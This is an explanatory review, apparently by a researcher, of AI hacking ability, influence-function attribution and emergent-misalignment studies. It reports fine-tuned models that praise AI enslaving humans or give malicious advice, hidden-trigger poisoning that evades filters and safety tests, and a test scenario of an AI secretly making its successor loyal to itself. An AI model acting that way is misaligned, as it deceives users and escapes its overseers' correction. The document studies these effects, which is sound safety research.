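The argument for practice is that Opus 5 is worse than Mythos 5 at hacking but is not a weaker model generally. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 set new records on some tests of coding and office work but remained behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. If hacking ability followed from programming skill alone, the two models should be about equal at both. Hacking practice would explain why Mythos 5 is better at finishing exploits than its programming scores suggest. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* attributes Opus 5's weaker cyber offence partly to the training Anthropic avoided.

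That inference holds only if Mythos 5 practised hacking during training. Anthropic says it trained Mythos Preview without explicitly targeting hacking. If it trained Mythos 5 the same way, neither Mythos 5 nor Opus 5 had that practice, so a lack of practice cannot explain the gap between them.

A difference in size could explain the gap instead. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Opus 5's parameter count, design and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic sells Opus 5 for half the price of Fable 5, the restricted version of Mythos 5, which suggests that Opus 5 may be smaller. This is weak evidence, since a company can charge less for many reasons. Mowshowitz also writes that most tasks do not need Mythos's "big model smell", an informal name for qualities that people associate with very large models. Programming benchmarks might miss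 these qualities, while a long and delicate exploit might depend on them.

The comparison is also limited because Opus 5 may have learned from a model that did practise hacking. Anthropic says Opus 5's training data include synthetic data generated by other models, but doesn't name the models or describe the tasks. If those data include Mythos Preview's solutions to difficult programming problems, Opus 5 may have learned some of the same habits that help with exploits. Opus 5 would then be evidence of how well a model can hack without direct practice, but not of how well it could hack if no model had ever practised. Anthropic uses the same sentence about synthetic data for Mythos 5.1, so training on other models' output is not unique to Opus 5.

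The comparison also depends on what "cyber tasks" means, and sources read the term differently. Willison takes Anthropic to mean that it did not train Opus 5 to exploit vulnerabilities. The trade publication SecurityWeek writes that the company avoided training on "offensive" cyber tasks, while *Claude Debuts Another Opus* says that it left out cybersecurity tasks altogether. On the narrower readings, Opus 5 could have practised finding and repairing flaws. Its scores, which are strong for finding flaws and weaker for finishing exploits, would then match what the practice account predicts.

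Even the broadest reading leaves difficult cases, because debugging overlaps with hacking. A developer could classify finding out why a program crashes as debugging, although a security researcher would recognise it as the first step towards an exploit. A model could do thousands of such tasks in training, and the phrase "did not deliberately train" would still be true.

The comparison provides very little evidence about the content account. Anthropic says its data cleaning for Opus 5 included "classification", which could cover many kinds of filter, and the removal of duplicates. The company does not claim, there or in its introduction to the cyber tests, to have removed hacking manuals or exploit write-ups. Opus 5 was probably trained on much the same kinds of public security text as Mythos 5.

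Opus 5 may also be more reluctant to hack. Anthropic turned off its safeguards for these tests, but some learned caution may remain, and Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model on Anthropic's tests. However, reluctance does not seem to explain much of the gap on ExploitBench. Reminders to keep trying raised Opus 5's average there by 5%, from 9.62 to 10.14 capabilities, and Mythos 5.1's by 7%. If Opus 5 had often given up on flaws it could exploit, the reminders should have helped it more.

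Finally, nobody outside Anthropic has audited the company's claims about its training. Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself, including all of those in the table. On another of its tests, ExploitGym, the model under test judged whether its own exploits used the intended flaw.

Anthropic has reasons to care how people read these results. It offers Opus 5 to the public while restricting Mythos 5, and Willison joked that the omitted training might keep the US government from shutting the new model down. Its statements may still be true. AISI's independent tests also found that Opus 5 is a capable attacker, but such tests cannot confirm what the company left out of training.

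If Anthropic's statements are even roughly accurate, the existing comparison shows that a model can find flaws and build many working exploits without targeted practice on hacking tasks. It doesn't show whether practice accounts for the remaining difference at the final stage, or how much training on hacking text matters.

### An experiment with four models

To settle these questions, a developer would have to train four versions of one model, one for each combination of pretraining with or without hacking text and post-training with or without hacking practice. The four versions would otherwise have the same size, design and training.

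The developer would start with two pretraining runs, one on a collection that includes attack manuals, exploit write-ups and contest solutions, and the other on a collection that replaces them with an equal amount of other technical text. Both collections would keep ordinary code, bug fixes and system documentation. The developer would also have to exclude text generated by any model that had practised hacking, since it could introduce the missing techniques into all four versions.

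The developer would then make two copies of each pretrained model. One copy would attempt automatically checked hacking tasks. As a control, the other would use the same amount of computation on programming tasks of similar length, with the same command-line tools.

Before training began, the developer would need to publish its rule for sorting tasks. For instance, finding the cause of a crash might count as programming, while using the crash to take control would count as hacking. Researchers who preferred a different rule would still know what the result meant. An independent auditor could check the task list and samples of the text without making either public.

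After the developer had removed their refusals, all four models would be given the same tests. The tests would use flaws that became public after the training data ended and give separate scores for finding a flaw, gaining partial control, completing an exploit and taking over a network. Ordinary programming tests would show whether removing the hacking text had damaged general skill.

Here are the results we would expect for complete exploits under each account. The numbers are invented and assume that the version with both text and practice solves 60 of 100 tasks.

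| Account | Text and practice | Text only | Practice only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 60 | 55 | 10 | 5 |
| General skill | 60 | 55 | 55 | 50 |
| Practice | 60 | 10 | 55 | 5 |
| A mixture that needs both | 60 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

A high score for the model trained with neither harmful text nor hacking practice would be very hard to explain except by general skill. If that model did badly, the two middle columns would show whether text, practice or both made the difference. The answer could also vary between tests. For example, general skill might be enough to find flaws, while finishing a browser exploit might need practice or knowledge of existing techniques.

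Released models cover only part of this table. Opus 5 resembles the "text only" version and Mythos 5 might resemble the version with both, but they may have started from different pretrained models. Moonshot's comparison of two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro is closer to a controlled test, but it removed hacking text and hacking practice together. No released model is known to have been pretrained without hacking text and then practised hacking, so the "practice only" column is empty.

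The full experiment would be expensive because it needs two pretraining runs of models large enough to complete real exploits. The developer should also repeat the post-training, since two reinforcement-learning runs with the same tasks can turn out differently. A single run would not be convincing evidence of a difference like the one between 4 and 13 successes.

Anthropic could answer half of the question at much lower cost. It could take the pretrained model behind Opus 5, repeat the post-training with hacking tasks in place of some programming tasks, and compare the result with the released Opus 5. The two models would have the same size and pretraining text. If the new version finished exploits as often as Mythos 5, practice would be a good explanation for the present gap. If it improved only a little, size or some other difference in training would be a more likely explanation. Anthropic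 could publish the scores without releasing the more dangerous model.

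## Tracing a model's answers back to its training documents

Training several versions of a leading model is expensive, but a developer can also study the model it already has. Training data attribution is a way to find the training documents that, if left out, would have changed a particular answer most. The direct method is to retrain the model without one document, compare the two models' answers, and repeat this for every other document, which can't be done in practice for billions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, use the finished model to estimate the result without retraining.

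### The formula and a case with three documents

The influence of a training document z on an answer a is

I(z, a) = ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The loss, L, measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is zero when the model gives the text a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability falls. The gradient ∇L(z) lists, for each of the model's weights, how fast the loss on the document would rise if that weight increased slightly. ∇L(a) is the same kind of list for the answer. The Hessian, H, is a table of how sharply the average loss on all the training data curves as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks any change that would make the model much worse at predicting the rest of its training data. The ᵀ means that we multiply the matching entries of two lists and add the results.

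A positive score means the document made the answer more likely. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the estimated effect of one copy of the document on the answer's log probability.

Suppose a model has two weights and three training documents. Weight 1 affects how the model phrases statements about passwords, and weight 2 affects which password it gives for one particular router. The answer we want to explain is the correct password, and its gradient is (−2, −2). If the two weights don't interact, the Hessian reduces to one curvature for each weight, say 40 for the first and 10 for the second, and we only have to divide each part of the gradient by the matching curvature.

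| Document | Gradient | Score without the Hessian | Influence | Influence divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual that states the router's password | (−1, −2) | 6 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Manual for another router, with the same phrasing | (−4, 0) | 8 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Forum post with the wrong password | (5, 2) | −14 | −0.65 | −0.22 |

For the first manual, the calculation is (−2 × −1)/40 + (−2 × −2)/10 = 0.45. If the model gave the correct password a probability of 50%, removing this manual should lower that to about 43%, and removing the forum post should raise it to about 62%. Without the Hessian, the manual for the wrong router would rank first. The formula assumes a small change to the training data, so its estimate is rough when removing one document in three and should be better when removing one in a billion.

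### What researchers have to approximate

The Hessian is a table with a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 52 billion weights it has more than a billion trillion entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the method workable at this size with an approximation called EK-FAC. It uses a separate table for each layer of the model and builds each one from two much smaller tables. They left out the weights for attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier words, so their scores miss anything the model learned in those weights.

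The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the weights would reduce the loss. Developers stop before that, so researchers adjust the Hessian to make the calculation possible. The adjusted formula estimates the effect of slightly changing the finished model while keeping it close to its current behaviour, which may differ from the effect of retraining it. Grosse and colleagues expect this version to miss major reorganisations inside a model during training. If a model's skill at exploiting flaws came from such a reorganisation, the documents that mattered most could get low scores.

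Repetition causes a different problem. If a thousand pages state the router's password, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Each page therefore gets a score near zero, even though the model might not know the password if all of them were removed.

Researchers also cannot score every document, because ranking a whole training collection for one answer takes about as much computation as pretraining. One shortcut is to score only the documents that share the most distinctive words with the question and answer, but this misses documents with a more abstract connection. Researchers can instead score a random sample, but it will probably leave out some of the most influential documents.

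### Facts and procedures

Grosse and colleagues studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The influential documents for the smallest model often just shared words with the question. When the researchers gave it part of a standard search program whose variables had meaningless names such as A and B, one of its top documents just repeated those letters. The largest model's top documents included the same search method written in another programming language. Influence was also spread over many documents, which suggests that the models did not produce their typical answers by memorising a few texts.

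In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same approach to compare facts with reasoning. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scored a sample of 5 million pretraining documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones. Both models calculated the slope of a line between two points, the smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one also solved linear equations.

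The researchers then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. They found it for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For mathematical questions, they found the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Some of the missing answers were in the sample, but in documents that ranked below the top 500. For example, a partial search of these lower-ranked documents found the result of at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

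Many of the top documents for the mathematical questions showed how to do the calculation. A formula or program for finding a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Each factual question mostly had its own set of influential documents. Ruis and colleagues say the models drew procedural knowledge from the mathematical documents, meaning knowledge of how to get to an answer.

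Code was strongly overrepresented among the documents that influenced the model's mathematical answers. This fits the general-skill account, in which training on one kind of precise text helps with another. But code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the correct reasoning less likely, so the result doesn't show that more code is always better.

Ruis and colleagues point out that the models might instead rely on rare documents that contain the answers, which their sample might have missed. They think this unlikely for such easy arithmetic, and I agree, but their method would give less assurance about an exploitation trick that only a handful of pages explain.

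### Later tests of the method

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions did poorly on all three tasks in the study. Two newer studies give a better idea of where they fail.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts or points of grammar, to check whether influence functions picked out the sentences that had made the difference. They worked well for some points of grammar. For facts, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both things that the fact connects, such as Paris and France. With one common method on Wikipedia text, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of them.

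Even facts can be hard to trace to particular sentences. Of the 3,221 test facts whose two parts appeared together at least ten times in Wikipedia, the model trained on all of Wikipedia had learned about 660. Sindlinger and colleagues then trained a new model without the supporting sentences, and it still got about 400 of those 660 right. It could have guessed some from related facts or from which answers are common. Similarly, a model trained on text about many devices with the password "admin" may guess that password for a device that never appeared in its training data.

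Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this uncertainty by training a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. EK-FAC found 70% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, and 45% when each appeared in 50 differently worded documents. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to less than 10%, and to close to zero when the training data included irrelevant documents phrased like the question. Simple word matching did well throughout because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

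Tracing is difficult partly because the usual gradient almost vanishes for words the model already predicts confidently. At a probability of 99%, it is a hundredth the size of the gradient Yu and colleagues propose instead. Averaging over a whole document also dilutes the contribution of the few words that contain the fact. Correcting both problems raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

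These results weaken half of the contrast that Ruis and colleagues found. Simple sums appear in so many documents that each one may score low even if the model remembers the sums. The other half is less affected, because repetition does not explain why documents on how to calculate a slope ranked so high.

Experiments that change the training data also provide some support. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) uses "procedural" in another sense, to mean sequences that a simple algorithm generates, and reports that certain kinds of these sequences strengthen particular reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) finds that starting with such data helps models learn language, code and mathematics afterwards. A model can therefore gain some skill from data that contain no facts about the subject.

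### Matching a model's words to its training text

A simpler approach is to search the training data for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. It finds the longest passages that the answer shares with any document, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows the documents that contain them, usually within about five seconds. In one example, the model solved a competition mathematics problem, and a line of its calculation appeared word for word in the post-training data.

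The tool is fast because it looks for matching text, which is easier than finding what caused an answer. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. A model could produce a common sentence without having seen that particular copy, and it could learn a method from a document without repeating any of its words. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to moral reasoning and found little exact overlap, with only about 1% of the copied tokens appearing in the model's final decisions.

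Exact matching is especially difficult with code, because renaming variables doesn't change what a program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it fell far behind a method that compares overlapping fingerprints of the code. A search for exact matches might therefore miss the source if a model copied a published exploit and renamed its variables.

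### What tracing might show about hacking

If the contrast between facts and procedures holds for security, a model's answer that gives a default password should trace back to pages that state it, provided the password is too unusual to guess. Reasoning about a memory error may instead trace back to ordinary code and programming tutorials. Working out whether a long message will spill into neighbouring memory requires following the program's arithmetic, and many harmless documents show how to do that.

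This is a prediction, because no attribution study of security tasks seems to have been published, and exploiting a browser is a very different task from finding slopes.

Tracing a real exploit would probably give a mixed result. The agents in ExploitGym escaped a browser's sandbox with published techniques, so that part of an attack might trace back to security write-ups, and understanding the program might trace back to code. Researchers could check by scoring each step of the exploit separately. If the write-ups ranked high at every step, that would favour the content account, but low rankings would be harder to interpret, because a thousand similar write-ups could each have a small influence and still matter a great deal together. Training a model without the write-ups remains the stronger causal test.

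Practice is harder still to trace, because the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning may not be in any collection that researchers can search. Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. looked only at pretraining data. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) argues that public text rarely records failed attempts, which is consistent with the practice account. The researchers behind it trained their own security model on generated data, so they have an interest in emphasising this gap. If they are right, searching the pretraining data would not reveal where a model learned to recover from failed attempts.

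### Who can see the training data

Outsiders cannot run these tests on the leading models because influence functions require both a model's weights and its training documents. Even the companies that let anyone download these models' weights do not release the documents. Grosse and colleagues worked with Anthropic's models, and Ruis and colleagues with Cohere's private training data, so other researchers can't fully repeat either study.

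Fully open models such as OLMo make a smaller version possible. Software for calculating influence is also available, including *dattri-LLM* (2026) and Bergson, the library that Sindlinger and colleagues used. Researchers could ask an open model for obscure default passwords and ask it to explain memory errors in unfamiliar code, with the variables renamed to prevent simple word matches. They would also need control questions that look similar but require no reasoning, like those Ruis and colleagues used. They could then retrain a small model without the most influential groups of documents to check whether the influence scores were right.

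Such a study could not show where the best hacking models got their ability. Qwen3-32B, which is about as large as the biggest OLMo 2 model, failed nearly all the university-level contest tasks before extra training, so an open model of this size may have little exploitation skill to trace. Grosse and colleagues found that the kinds of documents that influence a model's answers change as models grow.

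The companies could do this tracing themselves. Anthropic, for instance, could trace one of Mythos Preview's exploits and publish the proportions of influential documents that were security write-ups, ordinary code and other text, without releasing the documents or the exploit. But a ranking of documents by influence would be a poor guide to what to filter out of the next model's training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes a related point that the examples with the most influence on a model so far are not necessarily the best ones to show it next.

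## What "misaligned" means, and whether harmful material causes it

A model's training data, its abilities and its conduct are different things. People often say that a model that breaks into computers must be "misaligned", and some of them mean that its developers trained it on harmful material, which confuses the three. Researchers have tested how changes to training data affect a model's conduct, often using only a few thousand examples.

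### Three uses of the word

Some writers apply "misaligned" to training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) calls a dataset misaligned if fine-tuning on it alone makes a model broadly misaligned. Training examples can change a model's behavior, but this definition classifies data by their effect, so nobody can use it to predict which texts will do damage. A list of harmless facts might count as misaligned data while a hacking manual might not. People who call a model misaligned just because it was trained on something harmful assume an effect that they would need an experiment to show.

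Other writers call a model "misaligned" when its refusals weaken. *Accidental Misalignment* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an attacker can get a model to answer harmful requests. Developers want their models to refuse such requests, so a model that stops refusing isn't behaving as they intended. Refusals are also easy to count. However, the harm starts with the person who makes the request, and the same model may be honest and helpful to everyone else.

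In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) use "misalignment" to mean harmful behaviour that comes from the model itself, whatever the user wants. A misaligned model might give bad advice in order to cause harm, or pursue a goal its developers never intended. This meaning covers harm that nobody asked for, which a count of refusals would miss. It is also the vaguest of the three meanings, because it depends on what people intended.

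*Nature* published the reviewers' reports on that article, along with the replies, in a *Peer Review File*. One reviewer pointed out that people sometimes call a lack of guardrails "misalignment" and asked for a clearer definition. Betley and colleagues replied by distinguishing misuse, where a malicious person uses a model to do harm, from misalignment, where the model behaves dangerously without any such person. Another reviewer complained that "misalignment" is not a well-defined term and that the article does nothing to clarify it. This complaint is partly fair, because the main experiments count an answer as misaligned if a second model gives it a high enough score for harm, which is more a measurement than a definition.

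The table gives an example of each combination of hacking ability and conduct.

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to hack** | A model that can build a browser exploit and does so only for testers who have permission | A model that can build the same exploit and uses it on a system outside its assignment |
| **Unable to hack** | A small model that gives honest, harmless advice and fails at nearly every exploit | A model with half a billion parameters that gives dangerous advice after training on bad medical answers, but is far too weak to build an exploit |

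In their replies to the reviewers, Betley and colleagues say that fine-tuning made their models misaligned without any noticeable loss of ability or knowledge. The models used what they already knew to give harmful answers.

### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In each task, a user asked for ordinary help and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. In one example, the user wants a function that copies a file, and the code also gives every account on the machine full access to the copy. The researchers had removed all mention of security from the requests and all comments from the code, so the examples showed flawed software but did not explain how to attack it.

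On new tasks of the same kind, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected. They then asked it eight open questions on other topics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person should try. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice.

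Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They call it "emergent" because it appears mainly in stronger models. The rate of harmful behaviour was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers chose themselves, so it does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. They also wrote 48 more questions and registered them before running the test. A reviewer noted that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 3% of these or fewer. Betley and colleagues replied with much higher results for GPT-4.1 and argued that the exact rate matters less than the existence of the effect. That is reasonable, since the original model's rate was zero on the main questions, but it means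 that the 20% is not comparable with a rate from another set of questions.

### The three controls

A model might become misaligned because it was fine-tuned on a large amount of code of any kind, because the training made it less likely to refuse requests, or because insecure code is harmful in itself. Betley and colleagues trained a control model to test each possibility.

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the assistant does | Broad misalignment on ordinary questions? |
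|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary programming help | Supplies flawed code without saying so | Yes |
| Secure code | Ordinary programming help | Supplies sound code | No |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Something harmful | Helps | No |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | Flawed code, for example to teach a class | Supplies the same flawed code | No |

The secure-code model had almost the same training as the misaligned one, so fine-tuning on thousands of programming tasks is not enough to cause misalignment.

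The model trained only to stop refusing helped with harmful requests but did not turn malicious towards ordinary users. The insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones. Training can therefore damage either refusal or good behaviour while leaving the other largely intact. One reviewer doubted that the finding was new, arguing that earlier work had already found a single internal direction behind refusals, so a narrow dataset could be expected to weaken them everywhere. The results from the model trained only to stop refusing counter this objection, because weaker refusals did not produce the same malicious behaviour.

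The last control is the most relevant to whether harmful material causes misalignment, because its training data contained the same flawed code and only the users' requests were different. The control model did not become misaligned, which suggests that the code alone was not the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent made the difference, since an assistant that secretly adds a flaw to someone's program is deceiving that person, but not when a teacher has asked for a flawed example.

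The word "intent" may overstate what goes on inside the model. One reviewer proposed that words such as "for a security class" give the model a strong harmless context, which overrides whatever it would otherwise have learned. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Either way, identical code had different effects in different settings, so the code alone was not enough to cause misalignment.

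Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the legitimate-purpose data and confirmed that it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. The rate rose to 7.1% when they put each question inside a request that resembled the training data and included a remark that the user was preparing a class and had only legitimate purposes. A GPT-4.1 model trained on secure code stayed near zero under the same conditions, so the flawed code had some effect. In GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. The stated purpose therefore prevented most of the misalignment, but in GPT-4.1 it also partly hid what remained.

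### Data poisoning and mistaken goals

A reviewer also asked how emergent misalignment differs from data poisoning and goal misgeneralisation. In data poisoning, somebody plants training examples to make a model misbehave. In goal misgeneralisation, a model learns a goal that earns good results in training but differs from what its developers wanted, and the difference appears only in new situations. The reviewer argued that any misaligned goal would appear in new situations, so almost all misaligned goals might qualify as emergent misalignment.

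Betley and colleagues replied that the effects of the poisoning and fine-tuning attacks in earlier studies had spread only narrowly. A model trained to comply with some harmful requests went on to comply with similar ones, whereas their own model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. The same case can still involve both poisoning and emergent misalignment, because poisoning is a way for bad examples to get into the data and emergent misalignment is what the model learns from them. For example, an attacker could plant insecure code, which the researchers list among the dangers.

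They accepted that goal misgeneralisation is related, but said it is hard to claim that their models have goals. For example, it made no important difference whether they told the model in a prompt that it would get points or lose them. They therefore write about misaligned behaviour rather than "misaligned goals". This satisfied the reviewer who had asked, but another reviewer still thought that the model had inferred a hidden objective from the code and carried it over to ordinary questions.

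### Wrong answers and the persona explanation

Bad examples other than flawed code also have this effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to give wrong answers on a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. Training on wrong answers in any one of many subjects produced emergent misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

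To look for a cause inside the model, the OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many patterns, some of which people can interpret. One pattern became much more active after training on wrong answers than after training on correct ones. When they searched internet text for passages that activated it, they mostly found quotations from morally dubious characters, including a war criminal and a fictional villain. They called this the "misaligned persona" pattern.

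The researchers then changed the pattern directly, which gives better evidence than a correlation. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o led to misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. But the pattern isn't a complete explanation. The strengthened model was sometimes incoherent, and weakening the pattern eliminated almost all misaligned answers from the model trained on insecure code but only some from the one trained on bad legal information.

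On this explanation, a model answers as a character, and fine-tuning changes which character it plays. Owain Evans, a senior member of Betley's team, described the idea to Qureshi (2026) on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. An assistant who is kind and honest about everything except programming might write insecure code, and so might someone who is bad in many ways. The model is more likely to play the second character because people like that appear often in pretraining text, while people like the first hardly ever do.

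A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work, and why a legitimate request would prevent it. Suppose the model starts by assigning a probability to each of three characters. After each example, it multiplies each probability by that character's chance of writing flawed code, then rescales the three so they add up to 100%.

| Character | Share at the start | Chance of writing flawed code unasked | Share after three unasked examples | Share after three requested examples |
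|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful in everything | 98.99% | 1% | 0.1% | 98.99% |
| Malicious in everything | 1% | 50% | 98.9% | 1% |
| Helpful except with code | 0.01% | 50% | 1.0% | 0.01% |

For the malicious character, the calculation is 0.01 × 0.5³ = 0.00125, which is almost all of the total after three examples. The character who sabotages only code fits the examples equally well, but it started out a hundred times less likely than the malicious character and remains so. When the user asks for flawed code, all three characters are equally likely to supply it, so the shares do not change.

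Fine-tuning is not literally a calculation of this kind. If it were, the malicious character would take over almost completely after 6,000 examples, yet GPT-4o still answered most questions normally. One reviewer cited the low rates of misaligned answers as a reason to doubt that models learn misaligned personas at all, and Evans says his team has no full explanation. But OpenAI found that its fine-tuned reasoning model sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona", which is what the persona explanation predicts.

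In the persona explanation, harmful text has an indirect role. If a model can play a villain, it presumably learned how from stories, history and arguments in its pretraining data. Fine-tuning then only has to make the villain more likely. This fits a result from Betley and colleagues, who produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model with no post-training. They had to put the questions inside a programming task because the model answered everything with code, and they warn against relying on the exact rates. The result still makes it unlikely that the fine-tuning merely undid earlier safety training.

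### Misalignment from harmless-looking examples

If fine-tuning works by suggesting a character for the model to adopt, the examples need not be harmful. Betley and colleagues tested something close to this with 14,927 sequences of numbers. They told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue lists of numbers, and left that instruction out of the training data. The lists often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A model fine-tuned on them gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions matched the format of the training data. Fine-tuning on numbers that GPT-4o produced with no special instruction, or when told to be helpful, had almost no effect.

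Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset whose contents were even less objectionable. It combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers to innocent personal questions, such as the name of a favourite composer. Each of the 90 answers fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, but a filter that judged each example separately would have passed them all. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. When later questions used that format, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of cases and gave misaligned answers in 11%. Evans told Qureshi that the researchers had carefully kept politics out of the data, but the model still expressed Hitler's political views.

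Some traits can pass between models through data with no visible connection to them. Evans described a model that preferred owls and wrote sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the researchers had removed any numbers associated with owls. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model. Developers often train models on other models' output, and a filter for harmful content might not catch a harmful trait that spread this way.

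So harmful content is not necessary for misalignment, at least when a model has already learned enough to infer what the examples have in common.

### How good data can hide the effect

Developers rarely train a model on bad examples alone. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. They then asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code. It gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, and 25.0% of the time when it made up 90%.

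They call this conditional misalignment, because the behaviour appears only when something in the prompt resembles the bad training examples. The trigger can be harmless in itself. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model behaved well on general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was on a road trip.

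Further training can correct most of the misalignment, but not all of it. When OpenAI fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on secure code, 120 examples were enough to reduce misaligned answers to 0%. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared from the standard test, and with the Python instruction they fell to 0.41%. OpenAI's figure might also have been slightly above 0% if the questions had looked more like programming tasks.

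A good score on a safety test is weak evidence that a model's training data were clean, because a tester who has not seen the data is unlikely to ask about fishing trips.

### Fine-tuning on security text

None of these datasets was about hacking. Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on six sets of questions and answers, one of them on cybersecurity. They then tried 80 harmful requests on each version, using three automatic methods for getting round refusals, which made 240 attempts per version.

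| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 18.8% |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 20.0% |
| General instructions | 52,002 | 20.4% |
| Law | 500 | 21.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7% |
| Harmful answers, first set | 4,948 | 42.5% |
| Harmful answers, second set | 4,994 | 61.7% |

The model fine-tuned on the security text and the one fine-tuned on the legal text each answered 52 of the 240 attempts, seven more than the original model. Such a small difference could easily be chance. If it is real, it seems to come from fine-tuning on specialised material in general, since law is no more dangerous a subject than engineering.

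Training on harmful answers had a much larger effect. Those datasets show an assistant complying with requests for help with crimes, so they teach compliance directly, much like the second of Betley and colleagues' controls. They also contain more toxic language and roughly ten times as many examples as the security set, and the study cannot fully separate the effects of these differences.

The security examples were mainly defensive. One describes Android malware and recommends protection against it. The study therefore doesn't show what training on attack manuals would do. It also measured only refusals, not whether the models volunteered harmful advice to ordinary users. The results don't support the idea that training on security text makes a model malicious, but the study was not a strong test of it.

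### Pretraining text about AI

Pretraining data also contain much writing about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on people and research papers on how models might deceive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model learns from such text how an AI is supposed to behave. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The first trained on ordinary data. The second trained on the same data after a word filter had removed most discussion of AI, which took out 9.3% of the main pretraining documents. The other two trained on the ordinary data plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

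The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it situations with two possible actions. In one situation, the assistant could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the assistant's own. There were two sets of questions, and the invented documents covered situations like those in only one of them.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, situations like those in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
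|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text can clearly affect how a model expects an AI assistant to act. The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, which raised the rate by only six points, and only the good examples' effect carried over to new situations. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model that had read about badly behaved AI showed no clear preference in either direction and did not become consistently malicious.

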